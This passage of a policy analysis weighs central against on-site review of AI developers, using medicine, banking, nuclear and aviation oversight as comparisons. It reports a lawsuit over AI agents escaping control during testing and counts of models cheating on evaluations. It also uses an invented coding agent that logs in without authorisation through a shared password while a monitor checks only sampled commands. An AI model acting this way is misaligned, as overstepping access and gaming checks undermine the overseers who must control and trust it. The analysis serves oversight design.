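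The complaint says that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are self-reported cases, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. If a developer is sued over the number of incidents it finds and reports, its competitors have a reason to search their own logs less thoroughly. OpenAI has also objected that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified. A central reviewer could partly solve this by requiring every developer to do the same search.

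The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any unlawful profits, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each of two named defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total no more than $400,000, though it could count them differently. The orders and the evidence are likely to matter more. Myrow quotes the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, who thinks discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. She adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial. Cen and colleagues found that cases often settled after a court had compelled disclosure and clear flaws had emerged, so the parties may learn what caused an incident while the public and other developers do not.

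Other authorities are pursuing the same records. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, and Alabama has subpoenaed all potentially relevant documents, data and information (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless third parties oversee it (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry and could therefore compare companies, but such investigations can take years. The demands to preserve records may be the most useful step so far, because no later reviewer can examine checkpoints and logs that a developer has deleted in the ordinary course of business.

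### One secure channel

Developers often give security as a reason for limiting access, and a single reviewer has an advantage here because it is easier to secure one organisation than ten. Hurel and colleagues studied these risks for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, through workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They list seven categories:

- theft of the model;
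- reconstruction of its capabilities from what an evaluator sees;
- manipulation of the model;
- bypassing its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen credentials;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

They match these against six types of access, from ordinary queries to training data and computing infrastructure, and divide responsibility for the safeguards between developers and evaluators. This is more useful than a general warning about leaks. For example, an evaluator who reads training records on a company laptop poses little risk of stealing the model, so fear of theft is a poor reason to withhold those records. Accidental exposure is a better reason, but time limits and restricted devices can reduce that risk.

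Google supported the study, and employees of frontier developers took part in the workshops, so it probably reflects developers' concerns well. The study covers only private evaluators, not regulators or law enforcement, so it doesn't settle whether a central public body would be safer.

Whether a central reviewer would be safer for developers' secrets than separate reviewers depends on how one weighs a rare disaster. If five developers each used a separate reviewer with a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, an average of 0.1 developers a year would have their secrets exposed. A better protected central body with a 1% chance would reduce that average to 0.05, but a single breach would expose all five developers. The central body would also be a much more attractive target for a foreign intelligence service, and that could easily cancel out the better protection. Letting the central body's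 staff examine the most sensitive records on each developer's premises would be safer than collecting copies in one place.

A state body can also use knowledge that no private reviewer has. AISI argued that government evaluators can take account of secret information about threats, and the American centre's classified testing serves the same purpose. Secret information is most useful for questions like whether a model's advice would remove a real obstacle to building a weapon, and helps little in finding out what a grader rewarded.

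### Common questions and peculiar faults

To compare developers, a central reviewer has to ask them the same questions. The survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has 34 questions, including 16 on whistleblowing policies and three on internal deployment. Such a survey can show that a company lacks a policy its competitors have. It is much less likely to show that one team's grader gives full marks to a build that passes by improper means, because nobody writing questions for the whole industry would know that the grader exists. Companies also learn the questions and can prepare for them, as one would expect from Stein's theory of hierarchies.

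An agency's mandate also limits what it examines. In 2025, the American centre's mandate shifted to national security, including hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems. An agency with that mandate could thoroughly test a coding agent's ability to attack computer networks without checking which passwords the agent can access in ordinary use.

These objections apply to a reviewer that works only from a standard list. A central body could ask every company the same core questions, so that it can compare the answers, and leave part of its time at each company unplanned to follow up anything that seemed odd. Its staff would then need to return to the same company often enough to recognise what is odd there, which costs more and brings back the risk that they come to share the company's outlook. Hospitals face a similar choice when they hand ethics review to a central board.

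Brundage and colleagues propose to centralise the oversight of auditors. Private auditors would continue to review individual developers, while a non-profit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Developers would find it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and auditors could still know the companies they review well. Full reports would go to each company's board and executives and in some cases to regulators, who could compare them even where the public versions were redacted.

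This seems a better division of labour than sending every safety case to one distant agency, but an overseer that reads only finished audit reports would have the same problem as that agency. If an auditor never learned about the forgotten password, the overseer wouldn't find it in the report. The overseer would have to repeat part of some audits, with the same access to logs and staff. Developers have so far granted that access only by agreement and to very few people.

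## Central and local review compared in medicine and banking

Nobody has yet measured whether a central body judges AI developers better than reviewers who work close to them, but medicine and banking offer older comparisons of central and local review. American hospitals have handed much of their ethics review to shared boards. In many clinical trials, a doctor at the hospital judges what happened to each patient, and a central committee then judges it again. American bank regulators have closed local offices, and state and federal examiners take turns at the same banks, so economists could study what changed when the reviewer changed.

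### One ethics board for many hospitals

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on people before it begins. Thirty boards might once have reviewed the same plan for a study at thirty American hospitals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of American medical research, now requires a single board for most of the multi-site studies it funds. According to *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model*, the NIH policy took effect on 25 January 2018. The date for a matching change to the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human subjects, was 20 January 2020. The main purpose of requiring a single board was to remove duplicated work without weakening the protection of participants, according to *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023).

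Hurley's *FDA Proposes New Rule on Cooperative Research to Harmonize with Common Rule* describes two exceptions to the Common Rule's requirement for review by a single board. A law, including tribal law, may require more than one review, or the federal agency behind the study may decide that a single board is unsuitable. Under eCFR's *Cooperative Research*, each institution remains responsible for safeguarding the people in the research, so a hospital still has this duty after it hands over the review.

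In research ethics, facts about a particular study site are called local context. If thirty hospitals test a new sedative, for example, one may have many patients who speak a language the consent form hasn't been translated into, and another may have no intensive care unit. The lead doctor at a third may once have received a warning for enrolling patients without proper consent, and a fourth may be in a state where 18-year-olds need a parent's permission. The study plan contains none of these facts, so a distant board learns them only if someone at the site reports them.

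A hospital that uses an outside board signs a reliance agreement accepting that board's review. Green and colleagues report that by March 2023 more than 1,080 organisations had signed the standard agreement of SMART IRB, an NIH-funded platform. NIH then expects each site to send the information the board needs to consider local context. By 2022, the Trial Innovation Network, which runs single boards for American researchers, had supported over 70 studies through more than 800 reliance arrangements, or about 11 per study. Drawing on this experience, *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* (Johnson, Singleton and colleagues, 2022) recommends collecting local context in a standard way, preparing the lead research team to support the other sites, and separating the central board's job from that of each hospital's own research protection office. Central review in this form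 still needs informed people at every site, but they now answer questions instead of making the decision.

### What a central board may miss

NIH has never said exactly what local context includes. In *Local context review by single institutional review boards*, Morain, Bollinger and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts what the term covers. The panel included heads of university research protection programmes, people from commercial boards, investigators and community representatives. The study used a Delphi process, in which panellists answer a survey, see how the group answered, and answer again. Twenty completed the second round and 18 the third.

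Eighteen of the 20 agreed that reviewing local context should protect the rights and welfare of local participants, and 15 agreed that it should ensure compliance with laws and policies. When asked which goal mattered most, 10 chose compliance and 9 chose protection. A hospital that regards the form as a legal check will probably leave out things that a board concerned with patients would want to know.

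Most of the panel thought the board should consider four kinds of local information, but they were less sure that current processes dealt with each kind adequately.

| Kind of information | Invented example | Experts who thought current processes adequate |
|---|---|---|
| State and local laws | The age at which a patient can consent alone | 16 of 20 |
| The institution | No intensive care unit | 14 of 20 |
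| The investigator and research team | An earlier warning about consent | 12 of 20 |
| The population and participants | Many patients who distrust the hospital | 9 of 20 |

The theory of soft information would predict roughly this order. A lawyer can look up a state's law once and use the answer for every study there, whereas knowing that many patients distrust the hospital may require working with them. But neighbouring rows differ by only two or three people, so only the gap between the top and the bottom deserves much weight.

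The panel itself gave more practical reasons for the loss. Experts were unsure which characteristics of participants a site should report and who at the central board should read about them. They also pointed to a lack of standard tools for finding this information and to understaffed boards. Better forms and more staff could fix part of this, so knowledge that nobody can write down does not explain the whole loss. A few panellists doubted there was much to lose, because considerations of rights and welfare seldom differ between sites.

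The experts agreed that some studies should be exempt from the single-board requirement, but disagreed on which ones. Morain and colleagues began with 13 types of study, and only one won a majority. Twelve of the 20 experts supported an exemption for non-clinical studies in which the sites carry out different activities, which makes sense because one board saves the most work when every site does the same thing. Eight supported an exemption for studies of unique ethnic or religious groups.

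All of this evidence is opinion. Morain and colleagues did not count consent problems or injuries under the two systems, and they say it is unclear how single boards affect participants' protection. They drew their university experts from the 30 best-funded research hubs of one federal programme. Smaller hospitals, which have fewer staff to fill in forms, may lose more information than the panel thought.

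### Speed and consistency

The evidence on speed is also thin. According to Morain and colleagues, limited evaluations suggest that single boards shorten the time to approval, though perhaps by less than hoped, and others have warned that requiring them can cause delay.

A simple example shows how most of the saving can disappear. Suppose each of 30 local boards independently has a 10% chance of taking longer than three months. The chance that every hospital has its approval in time is about 4%. One central board with the same 10% chance of delay would raise this to 90%. But if each hospital must also send in its local information, and has a 5% chance of being late, the chance that everything is ready in time falls to about 19%. Hospitals that are ready can often start without the others, so the delay is less serious than it would be if all 30 had to start together.

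The case for consistency is simpler, because one board gives one decision on the study plan. In *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan for speeding up drug development, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) argues that the older system, in which dozens of sites review the same document, causes inconsistent timelines and adds a burden with no corresponding benefit to participants. The claim that participants get no corresponding benefit seems too strong. If ten boards each had an independent 30% chance of noticing a flaw in the plan, there would be a 97% chance that at least one noticed it. Real boards share training and guidelines, so their mistakes overlap, and a board that finds a flaw may correct it only at its own hospital. Even so, duplicated review has some value as a second opinion, and a central board's mistake affects every site.

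HHS wants to extend the single-board requirement to trials that receive no federal money. HHS's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drug trials whoever pays for them, and its current rules only encourage using a single board. The FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed making a single board compulsory for the American part of a study, with some exceptions. In June 2026, HHS wrote that the FDA "is considering rulemaking" on this. BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) notes that this step requires a formal process that can take more than a year. In August, the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026) listed single boards on the government's 2026 rulemaking agenda.

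The delay at least gives researchers time to plan a better study. They could record complaints, consent failures and injuries in privately funded trials before and after any new rule takes effect, then compare the two periods. This would directly measure how well participants are protected.

### Outcomes judged from a file

Clinical trials provide better numbers, because the local and central reviewers judge the same patients. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* describes the usual procedure. An investigator at the hospital first decides, for example, whether a patient has had a stroke. The hospital then sends some or all of the evidence, such as brain scans or video, to a central team of experts, who make their own assessment. Researchers usually base their analysis on the central assessment, although some combine the two. The review lists this procedure among the common trial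 practices that lack a strong evidence base.

In 2016, Ndounga Diakou and colleagues published a Cochrane systematic review of 47 randomised trials. *Effect of utilizing either a self-reported questionnaire or administrative data alone* reports that estimates of how well the treatments worked did not differ between the central committees and the on-site assessors. The paper found something similar in its own long-term follow-up of a trial of steroids given before birth, where questionnaires combined with administrative data gave much the same estimates as outcomes that an expert panel had confirmed.

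Central and local reviewers can disagree about many patients and still produce similar trial results. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* describes a stroke trial in nine European countries that measured disability 90 days after the stroke. Central assessors scored 98% of the surviving patients from video or audio recordings of interviews. Their score differed from the local one in 25.8% of cases, but each of the three treatments had similar results under central and local scoring. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means that a treatment had no effect, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval.

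| Treatment | Odds ratio from local scores | Odds ratio from central scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ceftriaxone | 0.83 (0.58–1.18) | 0.91 (0.64–1.29) |
| Paracetamol | 1.19 (0.88–1.61) | 1.15 (0.85–1.55) |
| Metoclopramide | 0.73 (0.54–1.00) | 0.84 (0.62–1.14) |

All three central estimates are closer to 1. The local assessors may have seen effects that weren't there, or the central assessors may have made more random errors, which blur real effects. The difference could also be due to chance. These figures don't show which set of scores was more accurate.

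### Why errors can cancel out

In clinical trials, the number of errors in classifying outcomes often matters less than whether they are equally common in both groups of patients. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, warn that these errors can bias the estimated treatment effect and make a real effect harder to detect. They study the case where errors are equally common in both groups, as one would expect when assessors are blinded, meaning they don't know which patients received the treatment.

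In a hypothetical trial, 100 of 1,000 patients on a drug have a stroke, compared with 200 of 1,000 on a placebo, so the drug halves the risk. If doctors miss one stroke in ten in both groups, they record 90 and 180, and the drug still appears to halve the risk. If they also record a stroke in 5% of the patients who didn't have one, the totals become 135 and 220, and the drug appears to cut the risk by only 39%. In both cases, a central committee would improve the individual records without exposing any favouritism. But if the doctors know who received the drug, believe in it, and miss 20% of the strokes in that group only, they record 80 and 200, and the drug appears to cut the risk by 60%. A blinded committee that saw all the evidence could remove this bias.

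Results from real trials fit this explanation. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* looks back at a trial that gave 4,881 patients aspirin with either clopidogrel or a placebo. Central assessment did not substantially change the estimated effects. The researchers concluded that it may add nothing clinically important in studies of minor stroke with well-controlled blinding and trained investigators. They expected it to help more when outcomes are complex or subjective, when sites differ in culture, or when doctors can guess which treatment a patient is on.

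Cancer trials are often open-label, meaning everybody knows who receives which treatment. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, a meta-analysis of such trials, found that local investigators slightly overestimated the effect of drugs on progression-free survival, the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies. It found no factor that explained the overestimate. It also found no such bias for response rates, the share of patients whose tumours shrink.

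Only about half of the reports that mentioned both local and central assessment gave both results. If the two results differed most in trials that published only one, the true bias is larger than the estimate in the meta-analysis. Unlike the audience in Dye's model, readers of these reports know that the missing results exist, so they have more reason to ask for them. However, a short article may not have had room for both results.

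### What the central reader cannot see

A central committee can correct errors only in the cases it receives. If a hospital doctor mistakes a small stroke for a migraine and the hospital sends only suspected strokes, the committee never sees the case. Local decisions can also prevent evidence from being collected. If a doctor decides too early that a tumour has grown and takes the patient off the drug, later scans cannot show when the tumour would have grown under treatment.

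The form of the file matters too. The nine-country stroke trial had roughly twice the disagreement of two earlier single-country trials, MR CLEAN (10.6%) and REVASCAT (13.2%). In MR CLEAN, one experienced investigator interviewed the patients and wrote reports that did not reveal their treatment, and a committee of five neurologists scored the reports. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* suggests that such reports leave less room for differing interpretations than recordings of whole interviews.

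This is a reason to be careful about treating agreement as a sign of quality. The person who wrote the report had already decided which answers to include. A committee that reads only the report will tend to agree with its writer, even about a patient whom the writer misunderstood. The recording produces more disagreement partly because it gives the second reader more information to interpret differently. A reviewer of an AI incident who receives the developer's summary is in the position of the MR CLEAN committee, while one who receives the full transcript is closer to the position of someone with the recording.

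### Banks whose local supervisors left

The local assessor in a clinical trial only describes the outcome, while a bank supervisor can also change it, for example by persuading a bank to lend more carefully. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela studied what happened when an American bank regulator closed some of its field offices. They compared the banks those offices had supervised with similar banks in the same place at the same time, so that a local recession, for instance, would affect both groups.

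After a closure, the affected banks increased their risk of failure by paying out more cash, borrowing more relative to their own funds, and lending more than the comparison banks. Gopalan and colleagues add in a 2017 summary of their work, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?*, that the results were stronger when the closure lengthened the drive between the bank and its regulator. They suggest this is because supervisors find it harder to collect soft information from far away. They conclude that the benefits of more local supervision seem to outweigh any conflicts of interest it creates.

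Extra risk isn't always a mistake, since a very cautious bank may turn away good borrowers. *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, by Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, offers more direct evidence of harm. Banks in this study also lent more and took more risk after offices closed, and they then had larger loan losses and failed more often during the 2008–09 financial crisis. Nearby supervisors had made banks set money aside for expected losses sooner, restricted large cash payouts, and given advice that raised banks' returns relative to the risk.

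Neither study cleanly separates lost knowledge from lost attention. Supervisors may visit less often when the drive takes three hours, and Gopalan and colleagues acknowledge that distance can also make supervision more expensive. The banks may have taken more risk only because they expected fewer visits. The driving-time result fits both explanations, but the remedies differ. A central body could pay for more frequent visits, but this would help less if supervisors learn what matters by living near the bank and hearing about it from other people in town. Regulators also choose which offices to close, and the comparison with similar banks makes it less likely that this choice explains the results but can't rule it out.

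### Two examiners for the same bank

Closeness is a disadvantage if local reviewers go easier on the people they know. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) looked for this leniency in US state-chartered banks, which state and federal supervisors examine in turn under the same rules. The law fixes the timing, so banks cannot choose a lenient examiner and federal examiners don't get the weaker banks. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, which were examined every 12 or 18 months.

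Agarwal and colleagues found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, and that the states partly reversed these downgrades by giving more upgrades. This doesn't by itself show that the federal ratings were more accurate. But the more lenient a state was towards a bank, relative to federal supervisors, the more likely the bank was to get into severe trouble later, so at least some of the lenient ratings seem to have been mistaken.

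The banks' own accounts also changed with the examiner. *Inconsistent Regulators*, an earlier version of the study, reports that banks declared more delinquent and non-performing loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits under federal supervision. The banks were probably admitting to bad loans that they would otherwise have reported later, since the arrival of a federal examiner is unlikely to have caused borrowers to stop paying within months. A reviewer's strictness can therefore affect what the reviewed organisation reports, as well as the reviewer's verdict.

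The reason for the leniency is less certain. In the earlier version, the researchers thought that industry capture and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of the differences. By April 2013, they attributed the gap to how much regulators cared about the local economy and to differences in staff and funding. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that state examiners hoped for jobs at the banks. A state supervisor may be lenient because strictness would reduce lending in the state, or because the office lacks the people to find problems, and rules against examiners taking jobs at banks would do little about either cause.

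Later researchers have also used the rotation. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) studies the effects of stricter supervision by treating which examiner a bank had early in the financial crisis as close to random.

The finding that local offices improved bank supervision is compatible with the finding that state supervisors were too lenient, because a field office of a national regulator and a state agency answer to different people. The field-office studies compare staff of one regulator who are near a bank with staff who are far away. The rotation study compares two agencies with different interests that both examine the bank. Together they suggest that a reviewer should work close to the organisation under review but answer to somebody who doesn't share its interests. Embedded assessment could meet both conditions if an outside body pays and protects the evaluators, but less easily if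 the developer selects them each year.

### What carries over to AI

None of these studies measured AI review, and AI developers differ from hospitals and small banks, but the findings can help decide which parts of a review to centralise. Central readers in trials did well when the important evidence fitted in a file, and they were especially useful when the local assessor could favour one result. They could also rely on large numbers of similar patients. Different parts of an investigation into the coding agent's unauthorised login meet these conditions to different degrees.

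| Question about the coding agent | Could a file contain the answer? | Similar cases | Suitable reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent overstep its limits in a given run? | Mostly, if it holds the task, transcript and access settings | Thousands of runs | Central readers who don't know which model produced the run |
| Did rewards in training cause the login? | Partly, since somebody may have to explain the graders and records | A few training runs | A reviewer who can question the training team |
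| Which safety test is weakest? | Hardly, since it depends on engineers' judgement | One set of tests | An interviewer on site who answers to an outside body |

The developer has a stake in all three answers, like the doctor who believes in the drug. Blinding would take little effort for the first question. For example, METR's counts of cheating by Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessor came from different checks. Readers who applied the same checks to both models, without knowing which was which, would have removed that difference in method. They would need the full transcripts, and a random sample of runs as well as those the developer had flagged, to avoid repeating the developer's omissions.

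Errors that cancel out in a trial can still matter in a safety case. If readers miss a tenth of the harmful runs by both an old and a new model, the comparison between the models still holds, but the reported rate of harm is a tenth too low for each, and most safety cases make a claim about that rate. Averaging doesn't help in an investigation of a single incident. A trial can tolerate disagreement about a quarter of its patients, but a developer that adopts the wrong explanation of the login may retrain the model and leave the password in place.

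An AI reviewer could use a standard form to ask every developer for its access settings and a list of its training runs, much as a central ethics board asks about state law. Asking for "local context" in general would probably work as badly as it has in hospitals. Central ethics boards also have an easier task, because the hospitals in a study follow the same plan, while AI developers use different training methods, tools and safeguards. The only exemption that most of Morain and colleagues' experts supported was for studies whose sites do different things.

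There are also far fewer developers than banks. Suppose two evaluators took turns reviewing six developers, each reviewed twice a year, and one evaluator found a serious problem in 10% of reviews and the other in 20%. Each evaluator would need about 200 reviews for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. At six reviews a year each, that would take more than 30 years. Developers and evaluators would learn about differences in leniency much sooner if two evaluators with the same access judged the same case separately and then compared their reasons.

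## What inspections and accident inquiries show about reviewers on site

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power in the United States, has long employed inspectors who work inside the plants every day. If working on site for an outside employer were enough, the regulator should learn of serious problems early. Official inquiries offer a way to check this, because investigators reconstruct who knew what and when. Nobody sets up an inquiry when an inspector catches a fault in time, so inquiries can't show how often on-site review succeeds. They are more useful for finding where information stopped before it reached someone who could act on it.

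### Resident inspectors

The NRC began the programme in 1978. Each plant has at least two resident inspectors, and the NRC has about 150 in all, including some at fuel plants and construction sites. They visit the control room, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed the problems it recorded. Plant employees can also bring them safety complaints. Most inspectors live near the plant, so the NRC discourages them from socialising with plant staff, requires them to disclose earlier relationships, and limits them to seven years at one plant.

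A federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw requires a nuclear plant to give inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have identified themselves and met the security and radiation rules. The plant must also give them an office. AI companies now promise evaluators much the same access, but without a regulation that requires it.

A small incident at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, shows what a resident inspector can contribute. In December 1998, the plant's staff found a leaking valve and planned a repair that didn't include looking under the insulation for corrosion. After an NRC inspector questioned the plan, they removed the insulation and found another leak around three quarters of a joint. A distant reviewer would be unlikely to think of asking that question. But according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation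 Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the summary of the agency's inspection report praised the plant's efforts and left out the inspector's prompting. Managers who read only the summary would have had a better impression of the plant than the inspector's experience justified.

### What the inspectors at Davis-Besse saw

In March 2002, workers at the same plant found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel head, the 80-ton steel cap bolted onto the reactor. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the auditors who work for the US Congress, says that cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked tube, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the head could have lasted another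 2 to 13 months. If both the head and the back-up systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

NRC investigators concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, although the NRC had an inspector on site throughout and its staff had most of the relevant evidence.

| Sign | Who knew | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained leakage of 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute after a repair in 1999, compared with 0.06 or less before 1998 | Resident inspectors and their supervisor | It was below the NRC's limit of 1 gallon, so nobody pursued it aggressively |
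| Boric acid on the air coolers, which needed 28 cleanings between late 1998 and May 2001 | Resident inspectors and their supervisor | The plant made cleaning routine, and NRC inspections of the work covered only radiation safety |
| Rust particles on air filters from May 1999 | Resident inspectors, who reported them | NRC staff left them out of the list of issues used to assess the plant |
| Boric acid on the vessel head in April 2000 | The senior resident inspector | He did not follow it up or tell his supervisor |
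| Tests in which leaking boric acid corroded steel at about 4 inches a year | Some NRC staff | Most NRC staff did not know the results |

The NRC task force thought three facts together would have revealed the problem. Coolant had leaked for years from a source nobody could find, steel somewhere in the building was rusting, and three successive inspections had found boric acid on the head that the plant's explanation didn't account for. The resident inspectors knew most or all of this by the spring of 2000.

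An invented calculation shows why each fact alone caused little alarm. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 1% chance that the head is corroding, and each sign is five times as likely if the head is corroding as if it isn't. One sign raises the chance to only about 5%, but three independent signs raise it to 56%. Three people who each know of one sign could all reasonably leave it alone. At Davis-Besse, the same few people knew of all three signs, but that was not enough, because somebody also had to consider them together.

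Much of this information was also lost as it was passed up to senior managers. The residents' supervisor recorded the symptoms in a daily logbook for about three years and usually raised such matters at a regional staff meeting, but several senior managers did not remember hearing about them. In 2001, a visiting team chose which of the plant's problem reports to examine from a list of short descriptions. The entry on the vessel head mentioned only leakage of boric acid from some drainage holes, and the team did not select it. The full report described red-brown deposits up to 1.5 inches thick and an estimated 15 gallons of material. The red-brown colour is a sign of corroding steel. A central AI reviewer that picked incidents from a developer's one-line summaries could easily miss a serious one in the same way.

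### Why they did not pursue it

The inspectors lacked some of the knowledge they needed to interpret what they saw. None of those the task force interviewed had been trained in boric acid corrosion. According to GAO, a company official said he had shown one resident inspector photographs of the rust-coloured deposits. The inspector did not remember them, but said he would not have considered them significant. A specialist might have recognised the danger, but information that inspectors considered unimportant did not routinely reach specialists.

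The same problem could arise in AI, where confidentiality has already limited what METR's first embedded evaluator could share with his colleagues. An evaluator who sees something odd in a training log may need to show it to someone with years of experience in that kind of training. If the access agreement forbids this, the evaluator is in much the same position as the residents.

The inspectors also trusted the plant. In 1999, the senior resident had inspected its response to boric acid corrosion of a valve and thought well of the planned improvements. A year later, he assumed that the plant would deal properly with the deposits on the vessel head. His earlier approval may have made him less suspicious, which is a risk for any evaluator who recommends a fix and later judges whether it works. The plant's staff removed only part of the deposits before restarting the reactor. The plant's own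 quality auditors praised the cleaning without having looked at the head or the videotapes.

The NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and sent its staff to plants with known problems, which reduced the chance that anyone would find evidence that the plant was performing badly. For about a year, Davis-Besse had one resident inspector instead of two. In 1999, when the coolers and filters were clogging most often, the NRC spent 1,422 hours inspecting the plant, compared with an average of 2,558 at similar sites in the region.

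The owner, FirstEnergy, also gave the NRC an incomplete account. In 2001, after cracks appeared at another plant, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors about their inspections. FirstEnergy's answers differed from its own records on how extensive the deposits were and how thoroughly it had inspected the head. NRC staff remembered seeing still pictures of tubes clean enough to inspect, but no video of the heavy red-brown deposits near the centre. The task force thought that accurate answers might have led to the discovery a few months sooner, so the company's omissions explain only a small part of the four-year delay.

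At the end of 2001, the NRC had the power to shut the plant, and its staff drafted an order to do so by 31 December, but they then accepted FirstEnergy's offer to close it in mid-February. GAO's consultants found serious flaws in the risk estimate behind this decision. The estimate was too low, but it still exceeded the level of risk the NRC generally accepted.

The NRC (2004) complained that GAO's draft report gave an unbalanced account of the NRC's actions, but it did not deny that it had failed. In *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, Bell (2004) notes that a senior NRC official's memorandum had described the agency's work during the 2000 shutdown as showing an institutional failure.

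In March 2026 the NRC adopted changes that, with earlier and proposed ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors, but the agency will record fewer findings of very low safety significance and do some inspections remotely. The NRC argues that plants have become safer over 25 years. An NRC employee who spoke to CNN while the cuts were still a proposal said that inspectors had found things the plants had missed, including significant safety problems.

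The improved record is a fair argument for fewer inspections, but the drop in recorded minor findings is more worrying, because nobody can connect small signs later without a record of them. Nearly every sign at Davis-Besse looked minor when it appeared, and rules introduced in 2000 had already kept minor issues out of inspection reports.

### The 737 MAX: one system in many documents

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of aircraft certification to the manufacturer's employees, who check parts of the design on the regulator's behalf. They are as close to the work as a reviewer can be, but the manufacturer pays and promotes them.

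Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' command. After two crashes killed 346 people, investigators suspected that MCAS had acted on readings from a single faulty sensor, DW reported. The FAA then asked a panel of experts from American agencies and foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had approved the system. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

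*FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) quotes the panel's central finding that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". According to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, Boeing's description also lacked full details of when the system activated and how strongly it could push the nose down. Boeing changed the design during certification and communicated key changes poorly. One change let MCAS move the tail stabiliser by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, so anyone relying on the earlier figure would have underestimated the movement by a factor of about four.

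According to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel thought the FAA knew too little about MCAS and had too limited a role in oversight to assess Boeing's work properly. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did delegated work. DW reported that the FAA lacked the people and expertise to oversee how MCAS changed the aircraft's handling.

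The same could happen with the invented coding agent. Suppose one document records that the agent can now retry failed commands, another that it has gained access to a shared password store, and a third that the monitor now checks only a sample of commands. Each change may be acceptable on its own. Together, they give the agent many attempts at reaching another server, the means to log in, and a fair chance that nobody notices. A reviewer who receives three separate notices has been told about every change but may still miss the danger. A single current description of what the agent can do would be more useful, and the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had to write one themselves.

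The House of Representatives' transportation committee, in its final report on the 737 MAX in September 2020, also described a simpler failure: Boeing did not give the FAA an important test result. In a simulator, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Certification guidance assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted as delegated reviewers for the FAA knew of the result, but they worked for the company that had a reason to keep it quiet.

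### Nimrod: a safety case nobody used

In September 2006, a British Nimrod military patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before the fire, should have identified this danger but misjudged it.

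BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote most of the safety case from documents, with too little input from the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod. It left about 40% of the hazards open, meaning it had not shown they were under control, but gave its customer the impression the job was finished. The Ministry of Defence's project team did not check the work properly. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported approval of the safety case without having read the reports. Haddon-Cave thought people at all three organisations assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

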